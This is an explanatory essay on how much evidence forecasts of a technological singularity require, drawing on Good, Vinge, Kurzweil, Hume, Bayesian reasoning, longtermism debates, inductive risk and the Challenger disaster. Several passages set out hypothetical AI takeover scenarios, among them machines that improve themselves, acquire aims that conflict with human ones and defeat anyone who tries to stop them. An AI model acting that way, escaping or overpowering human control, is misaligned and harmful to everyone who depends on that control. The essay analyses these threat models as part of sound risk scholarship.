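# Standards of evidence for low-probability, high-stakes forecasts: the technological singularity

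## What singularity claims say and why their evidence is disputed

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technical progress, usually through artificial intelligence (AI), speeds itself up until humans can no longer control or predict it. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a quantity becomes infinite and the equations stop giving sensible answers. In a 1958 tribute to his fellow mathematician John von Neumann, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technical progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Later writers turned the remark into forecasts, several with dates. Their predictions range from human extinction to an end to disease and ageing.

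There is no agreed case of a singularity to examine, although several technology executives said in 2026 that one had begun. The evidence is therefore indirect and consists of trends in computing, arguments about what a clever enough machine could do, and expert opinion. Whether that is enough depends on what is being forecast and what someone proposes to do about it.

### Three different claims

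The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) set out the best-known argument in three sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He first defines an ultraintelligent machine (later writers say "superintelligence") as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. This definition doesn't establish that anyone will build one. He then argues that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concludes that the first such machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The quotation site organism.earth omits this condition when it prints the sentence.

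The argument depends mostly on the middle sentence. If humans built the first ultraintelligent machine and it is a better designer than any human, it can plausibly improve on its own design. An explosion also requires each generation of machines to find the next improvement about as easy as the last, or easier, and Good writes "unquestionably" without arguing for this. The argument is also conditional, so it could be sound even if nobody ever builds the first machine.

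In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) kept the idea of a runaway increase in intelligence but emphasized the break it would cause, describing the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reasoned by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection can test them, whereas humans run trials in imagination and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials at much higher speeds would, he thought, differ from humans as much as humans differ from the lower animals. He considered greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the Singularity and thought it could arise in several ways: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman,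 and biological improvement of the brain.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who works at Google, offers another version. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, describe his Singularity as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence in the mid-2040s. Kurzweil derives it from his Law of Accelerating Returns, under which technology as a whole grows exponentially, and he extends the law past the Singularity to a time when intelligence spreads from Earth and saturates the universe. This is hard to reconcile with Vinge's view that our models fail at the Singularity, so a smooth growth curve through the 2040s and beyond would be evidence for Kurzweil's version and against Vinge's.

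Amnon Eden, of a London think tank called the Sapience Project, tried to find what such accounts have in common. In a self-funded report, Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that every careful account of a singularity by mid-century combines acceleration (some quantity, such as intelligence or computing power, grows at a rising pace), discontinuity (a turning point beyond which human affairs cannot go on as before) and superintelligence. His components sort the three versions like this:

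| | Acceleration | Discontinuity | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Machines design better machines | Human intelligence falls far behind | Machines |
| Vinge | Superhuman minds drive progress and create further minds, each sooner than the last | Existing models of the world stop working | Machines, networks or enhanced humans |
| Kurzweil | Technology as a whole grows exponentially | Humans fuse with machines, though the growth curve itself does not break | Humans merged with machines |

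Discontinuity is the component that fits least well. Kurzweil predicts a break in human life, but the trend he relies on has no break in it. Eden cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity because he sees no reason, on a cosmic scale, to rank this step above earlier rises in complexity. Even excellent evidence of acceleration, such as decades of faster chips, is therefore not evidence of discontinuity.

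### Whether it happens and whether it goes well

These claims leave open whether a singularity would be good or bad. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" once a good enough machine was put to work on designing a better one. He said that utopia or the extermination of the human race might follow, depending on how the machines handled the problem. By 1965 he wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early, but admitted a few paragraphs later that it might make the human race redundant. Vinge asks whether the Singularity can be avoided, then how bad it could be, and answers "pretty bad", with physical extinction as one possibility. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation devoted to the subject and since renamed, expected an intelligence explosion but did not claim to know when. It said that its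 job was not to predict a good or bad result, since there would be no point in trying to change the outcome if it were fixed.

A forecast of disaster therefore contains two probabilities, and they multiply:

P(singularity and disaster) = P(singularity) × P(disaster, given a singularity)

Someone who puts the chance of a singularity at 20 per cent, and the chance of disaster if one occurs at 30 per cent, should put the chance of a disastrous singularity at 6 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but the two estimates need different kinds of evidence. Growth in computing power is evidence about whether a singularity will happen, but not about what the resulting minds would aim for, so writers turn to arguments about goals. According to Eden, the danger in nearly all serious accounts is indifference, not malice. He compares it to the fate of the sea mink, which people hunted to extinction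 without intending to exterminate it.

Both sides treat the two steps as one. An enthusiast or an alarmist may present a chart of computer speeds as evidence of a coming utopia or catastrophe. Eden complains that critics attack the killer robots of the *Terminator* films and suppose they have also refuted the hypothesis of superintelligence. He thinks the word "singularity" is partly to blame, because writers use it for two different things. Those who mean artificial intelligence often expect catastrophe, while those who mean the amplification of human intelligence usually expect our descendants to overcome disease, hunger and ageing.

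### Believing, studying and acting

An ordinary case helps show how much evidence such a forecast should need, because several standards apply to that case at once.

Suppose a homeowner finds a crack above a door. Most such cracks are harmless, and her credence that the foundations are sinking is 0.05. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, given as a probability between 0 and 1. If the house is sinking and she does nothing, she will lose £60,000. Strengthening the foundations costs £20,000 and would prevent the loss. A surveyor who can settle the question charges £500. (The figures are invented.)

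She should not believe that the house is sinking, since the odds are nineteen to one against it, and she should not call in the builders at once. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Doing nothing has an expected loss of £3,000 (0.05 × £60,000), and the building work costs more than six times as much. The survey costs £500, with a 0.05 probability that she will then spend a further £20,000 on work she knows she needs. Its expected cost is therefore £1,500, half that of doing nothing, so she has good reason to commission the survey even though she does not believe the house is sinking.

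Each decision has its own threshold. On these figures, the survey is worth paying for once her credence passes 1.25 per cent, while strengthening the house without a survey beats doing nothing only if her credence is above a third. Belief presumably requires a credence above a half, perhaps well above. An evidential standard is a threshold of this kind, setting how much evidence a claim needs before one may believe it, investigate it or act on it. The burden of proof is separate and determines who must supply the evidence and who loses if none comes in. Faced with the same crack, an insurer may refuse to pay until the owner proves that the house is sinking, and a building inspector may keep people out until she proves that it is safe.

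New evidence changes her credence. If the door begins to stick, and doors stick four times as often in sinking houses as in sound ones, the odds move from 1:19 to 4:19, or about 17 per cent. The rule for this revision, Bayes' theorem, multiplies the old odds by the strength of the evidence, here four, so a credence of exactly zero can never rise. According to an account that Gizmodo published, Good, a Bayesian statistician, gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from any new data.

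A homeowner worried about a crack can pay £500 for an answer from a surveyor who has seen a great many cracks, and can put a price on losing the house. Singularity forecasters have no comparable record of past cases, no price for the loss, and no similar test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the ethics of AI asks in its closing note how much of the philosophical debate is really about AI and how much is about "an imagined technology".

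Good attempted the calculation anyway, starting from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million Keyneses, and doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million, to build it. Dividing the cost by the value gives a break-even chance of success of one in a billion. But Good also remarked that the "sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine's enormous value might be negative. If plus and minus a million Keyneses are equally likely, the expected value of success is zero before subtracting the building cost, and a slight change in the estimated odds makes it hugely positive or negative. The arithmetic is correct, but it greatly magnifies any uncertainty in the inputs.

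Whether to believe a singularity forecast, whether to study it and whether to act on it are separate questions. Belief depends on the evidence that the forecast is true. The decision to study it also depends on what the study would cost and what it might find, so a modest credence can be enough. Good did not apologise for speculating, because he thought any endeavour needs most speculation in its early stages. Researchers who met at two European conferences on computing and philosophy, in 2009 and 2010, took a similar view. Eden, who organised the sessions, reports that none of the participants wanted to ignore the risks of AI and that their main conclusion was that the issues deserved further clarification. People who attend a session on the singularity are not a representative sample, but they could reach this conclusion without believing in a singularity. Whether to act is a harder question,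 because actions range from funding a few safety researchers to banning a line of research, and the consequences of being wrong vary with them.

### Who thinks a singularity unlikely

Many people who forecast a singularity think it likely, although discussions of the evidence often assume that it is a long shot. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good held it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil calls the Singularity our "destiny". Someone who gives the forecast a probability of 0.6 needs only an ordinary concern for their own safety to take it seriously, not a special principle about remote dangers, and the dispute is over whether the 0.6 is justified. Arguments about tiny probabilities matter to people who think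 the forecast is probably false and wonder whether they may therefore ignore it.

Fisher and Severini classify these attitudes by whether people expect advanced AI to transform society, a question they regard as prior to whether it would help or harm humanity. "Transformationalists" expect that it will, while "skeptics", a looser group, do not believe that AI can or will live up to such expectations. They divide each camp into strong and weak forms according to its tolerance for epistemic risk, roughly the risk of being wrong in what one claims to know.

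Strong transformationalists hold that the change is inevitable, and Fisher and Severini count Vinge and Kurzweil among them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom represents the weak form. He thinks it likely that present trends will continue and that superintelligence will prove feasible, but he treats neither as guaranteed. Weak skeptics are also willing to make long-term forecasts, but they expect a different trajectory. Theodore Modis, for instance, expects growth under competition to level off. Strong skeptics such as the philosopher Margaret Boden doubt that long-range forecasts of technology are meaningful, or at least that they deserve priority. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini place near her, limited his own estimate of AI's effects to ten years. Declining to forecast provides no probability for an expected-value calculation, though it is easy to misread as a very low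 one.

Fisher and Severini argue that transformationalists, who believe human-level AI is approaching, must show that intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over long periods, and that technology will go on growing exponentially. The strong form of the view must also show that all this is certain. That seems impossible, though it is less clear who holds the strong form. Vinge's 1993 essay describes how the Singularity might never come. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, he wrote, the hardware of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress in chips could flatten out before anything "woke up". He thought the Singularity inevitable only if it is possible, in which case competition between governments and firms would make it happen. The weak form needs only evidence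 that its premises are probable, and skeptics need the same kind of evidence for any forecast they make.

In 2005 Modis fitted a levelling curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at about 72 per cent, a figure he offered as notional. Fisher and Severini put internet use in the United States at around 92 per cent and still rising. They also maintain that the questions dividing the camps, including the future path of technological growth, are not open to scientific proof. That seems too strong, because although nobody can prove today what the curve will look like in 2045, Modis named a specific level, and a count of internet users was enough to show that it was too low.

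## The case for limiting concern to established evidence

People who decline to worry about a singularity until there is better evidence are usually applying an old rule. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote that a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". The wise man fully expects what has always happened to happen again. When experience is mixed, he compares the number of cases on each side, so that a hundred against fifty leave him in doubt and a hundred against one leave him fairly sure.

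Hume also held that people learn what causes what from experience and cannot work it out by examining their ideas. Together these views give a short argument about superintelligence:

1. Only experience can teach people what a given cause will produce.
2. Nobody has experience of a machine that far surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual work.
3. So nobody is entitled to a confident belief about what such a machine would do.

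The conclusion counts equally against confident forecasts of extinction and confident forecasts that the machine would be harmless. Premise 1 also needs some care, because experience of one thing is often evidence about similar things. Engineers, for example, predict how much weight a bridge will carry before anyone has built it.

Hume knew that a person could follow his rule and still be wrong. He described an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost, which were true. Hume thought the prince reasoned justly, since nothing in his experience resembled the effects of frost. In a note, Hume explained that nobody in a hot country can have experience of what water does in a cold one. The record of past inventions has a similar gap, because the forecast concerns machines that are better than people at designing machines, and nearly every machine in the record was worse.

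A remark in Hume's essay *Of Commerce* (1752) may be a stronger objection to singularity forecasts. He advised anyone planning a particular affair not to "connect too long a chain of consequences together", because something is sure to upset the reasoning. Ten steps that are each 90 per cent likely, given the ones before, leave a 35 per cent chance that all ten hold. Forecasts of disaster depend on such a chain: machines match human designers, improve themselves, acquire aims that conflict with ours, and defeat whoever tries to stop them. A long chain lowers the probability of its conclusion but doesn't reduce it to zero.

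The English mathematician W. K. Clifford made the rule about belief a moral one, writing in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." The essay opens with a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them, and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The ship sinks and he collects the insurance. Clifford thinks the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had come home safely, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence before him.

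Critics of singularity forecasts can apply Clifford's rule against unsupported belief to the forecasters, but his shipowner's unsupported belief was that everything would be fine. Clifford also wrote that we often have a duty to act on probabilities before the evidence justifies belief, because we get better evidence by acting and observing the results. He would not have objected to a homeowner paying for a survey while doubting that her house is sinking. His rule therefore supports withholding belief from a singularity forecast, and perhaps from the opposite forecast too, but it gives no reason to stop investigating.

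### How extraordinary the evidence must be

"Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is a slogan that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous in his television series *Cosmos* in 1980. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi had used a similar form in the 1970s. Neither adjective is precise, but Bayes' theorem gives both a meaning. Statisticians call the number by which the evidence multiplies the old odds its likelihood ratio, which was four for the homeowner's sticking door. An extraordinary claim is one with very low odds at the start, and extraordinary evidence is evidence with a very high likelihood ratio. How high depends on where the claim begins and how far it has to climb:

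| Starting credence | Ratio needed to reach 1% | To reach 50% | To reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | already above | 9 | 171 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | about 1,000 | about 19,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 10,000 | about 1,000,000 | about 19,000,000 |

Someone who initially gives the singularity a one-in-a-thousand chance needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 19,000 to become 95 per cent sure of it, but a ratio of only about 10 to raise its probability to 1 per cent. If 1 per cent is enough to justify a study, as it nearly was for the homeowner's survey, then fairly ordinary evidence can justify studying a claim that seemed very unlikely at first.

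Evidence can look impressive and still have a likelihood ratio near one. One would expect decades of faster chips whether technology is on Kurzweil's exponential curve or, as Modis thinks, on the early part of a curve that later levels off. The chart is therefore weak evidence for either over the other, however steep it is. Testimony can also leave an unlikely claim improbable. If witnesses falsely report a certain kind of wonder once in a thousand occasions, a report from one of them has a likelihood ratio of at most a thousand, and a claim with a prior probability of one in a million rises only to about one in a thousand. Hume similarly held that testimony establishes a miracle only if its falsehood would be still more miraculous.

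Most of the disagreement is about the prior odds, which Bayes' theorem doesn't supply. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, so the claim was hardly extraordinary to him. A skeptic who starts at one in a million may read the same papers, assign every piece of evidence the same likelihood ratio as Good, and still end up thousands of times less confident. Calling the claim "extraordinary" expresses a low prior without justifying it.

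### A small credence with enormous stakes

In December 2025 the philosopher David Thorstad, who also disputes the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion, named a way of arguing that avoids the demand for evidence: the "nontrivial probability gambit". His target was longtermism, the view that shaping the far future should be among our chief moral priorities. Many longtermists rely on a "time of perils" hypothesis, under which the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall and then stay low for a very long time. If that is right, surviving the next few centuries secures an immense future. The gambit runs as follows:

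1. A critic says that the hypothesis is implausible to begin with, and that nobody has offered enough evidence to change this.
2. The defender disputes neither point, but assigns the hypothesis a small credence anyway, perhaps 1 per cent.
3. The defender multiplies this credence by a value so large that the product exceeds the value of any ordinary project.

In one calculation that Thorstad quotes, a blogger starts from an estimate of 10^52 happy future people and gives it a 0.01 per cent chance of being right. That leaves 10^48 expected people, so reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 is worth 10^28 lives. The calculation includes no evidence about the future population, and once the 0.01 per cent is assumed, the large result comes from the size of the original estimate.

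Thorstad objects that one could ask for a small probability, such as 1 per cent, for any hypothesis. He invents a "time of Carol", in which a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings for a very long time, and a "time of carols", in which everyone must listen to endless Christmas music. He would readily give the second a probability below 10^-100. He argues that most detailed claims about the far future must have tiny probabilities, because they exclude one another and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one. The time of perils hypothesis also combines several claims: that the risk this century is something like 10 or 20 per cent, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude, and that it will remain low for perhaps a million years or more. Even if each claim had a generous one in five chance, given the others, the chance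 that all four are true would be 0.16 per cent. A defender who answers six separate objections by asking for a 1 per cent chance each time lowers the overall probability by twelve orders of magnitude.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, one of the people Thorstad criticised, replied in the comments on the post that the 1 per cent was only an illustration and that he had never tried to establish it. His point concerned what he called the "best model fallacy", the mistake of choosing the most likely account of the future and then calculating expected value as if that account were certain. An earlier paper of Thorstad's had called the time of perils "probably false" and drawn conclusions about how much it matters to reduce the risk of extinction. Chappell replied that a hypothesis that is probably false can still dominate the calculation, so the critic must show that its probability is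 negligible. He also objected to how Thorstad assigned the burden of proof, arguing that people start out disagreeing about what is implausible and that neither side may treat its own prior as the default that the other must overturn.

Other commenters thought the Carols a poor comparison because hardly anybody wants a future of compulsory carols, whereas most people want humanity to survive and will work for it. They thought this made a lasting fall in risk less arbitrary than it looks. Another defended Thorstad's suspicion of invented weights with an example about gravity. Suppose seven-year-olds must choose an exponent for how gravity weakens with distance, and 60 per cent pick the correct −2, 20 per cent pick −20 and 20 per cent pick −200. The average is an absurd −45.2 because giving every option substantial weight lets the most extreme one dominate.

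Chappell is right that a claim can be probably false and still not be safe to ignore, as the homeowner's crack shows. But the homeowner's 5 per cent was worth multiplying because builders have seen a great many cracked walls, and no comparable experience supports a 1 per cent chosen to show how expected value works. Anyone who wants to act on that calculation still has to defend the probability. It doesn't follow that the right probability is 10^-100, which would need a defence too.

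### When an "if" turns into a "then"

Complaints of this kind predate the present AI boom. In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, criticised ethicists who debated immortality, mind-reading machines and other hoped-for products of nanotechnology. In the pattern he called "if and then", a speaker begins with a technology that might conceivably arrive, drops the "if" partway through, and ends with a consequence that demands attention now.

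Nordmann's clearest example is the conquest of ageing. He doesn't object to saying that if we could make people immortal, we would have to ask whether withholding immortality amounts to murder. He objects to shortening this to the claim that anyone who doubts medicine can deliver immortality within a relevant time is complicit in murder.

The "if" in a forecast is especially easy to lose when the forecast extends a growth curve. Nordmann cites the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words through electrodes. Patients had managed 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, four years later. According to the minutes, communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. The forecast rests on two data points, and any number of curves pass through two points. Nordmann contrasts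 this with the response to global warming. By his account, the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible and only then looked for ways to slow it, without anyone calling for an ethics of life under water.

One of Nordmann's targets was a 2006 essay on AI by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well prove false, so it is important to consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of reversing the burden of proof, much as creationists do when they demand absolute proof of evolution, and of treating uncertainty as if it made the two outcomes equally probable. The second charge seems unfair, since Bostrom asked only that people consider the possibility. Nordmann also described the machines as "something that remains incredible". That judgement has not held up well.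 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computing power has grown faster than Kurzweil predicted since about 2010, and AI's progress has changed estimates of when it might match human professionals. A well-informed person's disbelief is some evidence against a forecast, but what such people find incredible can change within twenty years.

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, they would leave scientific progress without guidance and rule out some of their most important projects. She considered speculation a red herring and thought ethicists, scientists and others should concentrate on whatever does most to promote what is valuable. In her view, ordinary cost-benefit analysis sometimes recommends preparing for a very unlikely outcome because it would do so much harm. *Dirty Hands,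 Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* makes a milder case for speculation about computing, as a way to notice values and raise questions that might otherwise go unasked. Grunwald observes in *Explorative Nanophilosophy* that large parts of nanoethics are misguided if its critics are right.

Roache deliberately left aside another of Nordmann's complaints, that speculative talk makes scenarios seem more probable than they are. It is a good complaint, but the remedy is to estimate the probability of a singularity separately from the probability of disaster if one occurs. This keeps the "if" explicit, though the numbers may be poor. Nordmann would rather skip the estimate and look at the present, asking for instance which visions already guide funded research. That was a reasonable way to set aside immortality in 2007, but it works less well for advanced AI, which companies are now spending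 heavily to build.

### Attention as a scarce resource

Nordmann called ethical concern a scarce resource that nobody should squander on incredible futures. He wrote that while ethicists discussed machines that read thoughts, they were neglecting deep-brain stimulation, which already changed patients' movements and moods when it was switched on. The argument depends on three premises: attention is limited, attention to speculative dangers reduces the attention available for present ones, and shifting it back to present dangers would do more good.

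Many writers made this case in 2023, after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, began to warn about where the technology was heading. In June, the journal Nature argued in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to build it, which helps technology firms attract investment and weakens the case for regulation. The editorial added that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, had already complained of "sci-fi" dressed up as science, and said that attention to imagined long-term risks does a disservice to people AI is harming now. A group of AI researchers, writing in The Conversation (*Let's focus on AI's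 tangible risks*), called "super AI" an even more speculative concept than general AI.

People who would limit concern to established evidence could point to real harms. In *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, Spiegel (2024) writes that most people underestimate dangers such as facial recognition, predictive justice and predictive insurance, and overestimate the danger that an armed machine with its own goals will wipe out the human race. She is describing two errors of judgement, which people could make even if their attention were unlimited.

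The second premise is the doubtful one. Warnings about extinction may draw attention away from present harms, or they may get more people interested in AI's dangers of every kind. Settling this requires evidence about how readers, funders and ministers behave, not just reflection. Some work also addresses both present harms and the risk of extinction. Brauner and Chan replied in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (TIME, 2023) that dealing with current problems could help prevent extinction. Spiegel's own example supports them. Developers often cannot explain how a learning system reached a decision, and a method for finding out would help a rejected insurance applicant today and might help people control a far more capable system later.

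Nature's reasons concern the effects of talking about the danger, not whether it is real. If the danger were very likely, a bad effect on regulation would be a reason to talk about it differently rather than to stop. The argument therefore depends on a low probability, which Nature takes for granted in its headline. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the machines*, replied that the journal had failed to consider the consequences of being wrong.

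The third premise is about the effect of adding one more person or pound, so it depends on how many people already work on each problem. If a thousand researchers study biased algorithms and five study loss of control, one more researcher may achieve more in the smaller group even if bias is the larger problem. Nature's advice looks much better if those numbers are reversed.

### What "established" means

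The same Nature editorial warned that a race to build AI weapons was raising the risk of catastrophic conflict. This is also a forecast of a disaster that has not happened, but the editorial gave it as an example of what people should discuss instead of speculation. Presumably the editors thought there was a better kind of evidence for it. But "established evidence" can mean at least three things: harm that people have already observed, published findings about what causes the harm, or any observation that makes the harm more probable.

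Suppose engineers have built a dam of an entirely new design above a town. If it starts to give way, nobody will have time to leave.

If only observed harm counts, people living below a dam have no cause for concern as long as no dam of that design has ever failed. This standard gives the same result for a sound dam and a rotten one until the rotten one fails and the people below drown. Human extinction could never meet the standard, because nobody would be left to observe it. The standard is still sensible for harms that happen one at a time and leave people able to put things right. For example, a firm that discovers its hiring software rejects good applicants can stop using it and compensate them.

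Published causal findings do better, because research on how seeping water carries soil out of other dams would count even though none of them shares the new design. But someone must have studied the right mechanism, and must then judge whether the result applies to a structure that nobody has tested to destruction. This problem is harder for AI. Researchers can measure how much today's systems help to design their successors, which bears directly on Good's argument, but they cannot run an experiment on the aims of a superintelligence that doesn't exist. Those who call for evidence-based AI policy therefore have to decide how far findings about weaker systems apply to stronger ones.

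The loosest standard admits any observation that raises the probability, such as muddy water at the foot of a dam. Suppose a dam has a one in 10,000 chance of failing this year, and muddy seepage is fifty times as common in dams about to fail as in others. Seeing it raises the chance to about 0.5 per cent, which is enough to send an inspector that afternoon, though perhaps not enough to abandon the town. This standard gives a warning in time, but it excludes almost nothing. Every faster chip slightly raises the probability of a singularity, and an election win by a politician called Carol very slightly raises the probability of Thorstad's dictator.

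The fifty is the important fact about the muddy water, and "established" doesn't capture it. The word does let a critic change standards without noticing, dismissing a laboratory result about AI because nobody has died and then accepting a warning about AI weapons because the mechanism is plausible. A believer can do the reverse, presenting a trend that barely raises the probability as though it were a finding about what causes disaster. Both should have to name a standard and apply it to every danger under discussion.

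### Survival stories

People usually demand evidence from whoever predicts disaster. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne reply that those who dismiss the danger are telling equally speculative "survival stories", or accounts of how humanity survives. Progress might stall before machines overtake us, governments might agree to stop it, or the machines might turn out to be easy to control, but nobody has observed any of these outcomes either.

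Dismissing the danger can require great confidence in each possible escape. Suppose that disaster occurs only if all three of these escapes fail, and that they are independent and equally likely to work. For the chance of disaster to be one in a thousand, each escape needs a 90 per cent chance of working. If each has an even chance, the risk of disaster is one in eight. Few people who find the danger absurd have said which escape they are relying on, or why they trust it so much.

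But "equally speculative" goes too far, because the disaster happens only if every possible escape fails. A person can also doubt an outcome without explaining what will happen instead. I can be nearly certain that a particular lottery ticket will lose without knowing which ticket will win. If a disastrous singularity is one narrow possibility among a great many, as Thorstad thinks most strong claims about the far future are, then doubting it needs no more explanation than doubting the ticket. However, anyone can find out how many tickets a lottery has, whereas the number of possible futures depends on how finely one divides them up. A disaster that many different machines could cause by many different routes may account for a large share of those possibilities.

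## The case for taking unlikely disasters seriously

A person can doubt a disaster for good reasons and still be wrong, and some mistakes cost far more than others. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this affects how much evidence even a scientist should ask for:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
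2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as scientists, and not only as citizens.

Rudner would want far more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

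Carl Hempel, another philosopher of science, later named this problem inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. How large a chance is tolerable depends on the harm the error would do. Heather Douglas (2000) explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that Hempel also limited the role of values, which help decide how much evidence is enough but are not evidence themselves. A poisoned drug would do terrible harm, but that doesn't make the drug more likely to be poisoned. Likewise, the harm from a disastrous singularity is no reason to raise our credence in one. It can only change how low that credence must be before we may ignore the danger.

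Institutions already set different standards for different errors. In a later chapter, *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas contrasts an emergency room with a criminal court. The emergency room accepts many false alarms about heart attacks because sending home someone who is having one could be fatal. The court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

Suppose that missing a real case does harm M, a false alarm does harm F, and the case has a probability p of being real. Treating it as real is the better choice when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p is greater than F/(F + M). Suppose, for illustration, that missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as a needless admission. Doctors should then admit anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of having one. If, again for illustration, convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting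 a guilty one, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 91 per cent. The doctors and the jury could therefore be equally unsure of the facts and still be right to decide differently.

One reply to Rudner is that scientists should report the probability and let other people decide what to do about it. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the value judgement comes back. This answer seems too quick, because a forecaster who gives a range of 1 to 10 per cent has accepted a claim about the probability but left the decision about what to do to the reader. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, calls the criticism of Rudner's argument justified, although she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

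Douglas has a better answer, which concerns the judgements people make before anyone calculates a probability. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. A pathologist who tends to call doubtful slides healthy makes dioxin look safer and may weaken the rules that protect people from it, while one who tends to call them cancerous may lead to needless regulation. Either way, the statistician receives data that already include the pathologist's judgement. People who forecast a singularity make similar choices when they decide which trend to extend or what to count as human-level performance.

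### Big bang, low bar

Huw Price, a philosopher who helped to lead two Cambridge centres that study AI and existential risk, thinks that people debating AI in public often overlook how much harm a mistake could do. He holds that the worse a disaster would be, the smaller its probability must be before people may disregard it. Price (2024) proposes the title of his paper, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, as a slogan for this principle, hoping it will become as familiar as "correlation is not causation". He mainly criticises the Nature editorial against talk of AI doomsday. He says he is not taking a side on how dangerous AI is, but he objects that Nature dismissed the warnings of leading researchers without the expertise, or anything close to the certainty, needed to dismiss a possible extinction.

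Price's chief example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had impaired the O-rings, elastic seals in the joints of the booster rockets. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, the company responsible for the boosters, learned that the launch temperature would be about 26°F (−3°C) and advised against flying below 53°F (12°C). According to one of them, Roger Boisjoly, a NASA official on a conference call that evening said he was "appalled", and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The Online Ethics Center describes NASA's attitude as a reversal of the usual burden of proof. Boisjoly had to show that the flight was dangerous, when he was used to people having to show that a flight was safe, and he lacked the hard data he had been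 requesting for months.

The Challenger case is a little more complicated than Price suggests. The people on the conference call did require too much evidence before acting on a warning, as Price says. But the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials above them, who made the final decision, had never heard about the engineers' advice. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

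In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Price describes the managers' figure as the level of safety they were aiming for, whereas Feynman treats it as their estimate. NASA may not have distinguished its target from its estimate. Jones, who works at NASA, writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the agency estimated the risk at whatever level people would find acceptable and didn't check.

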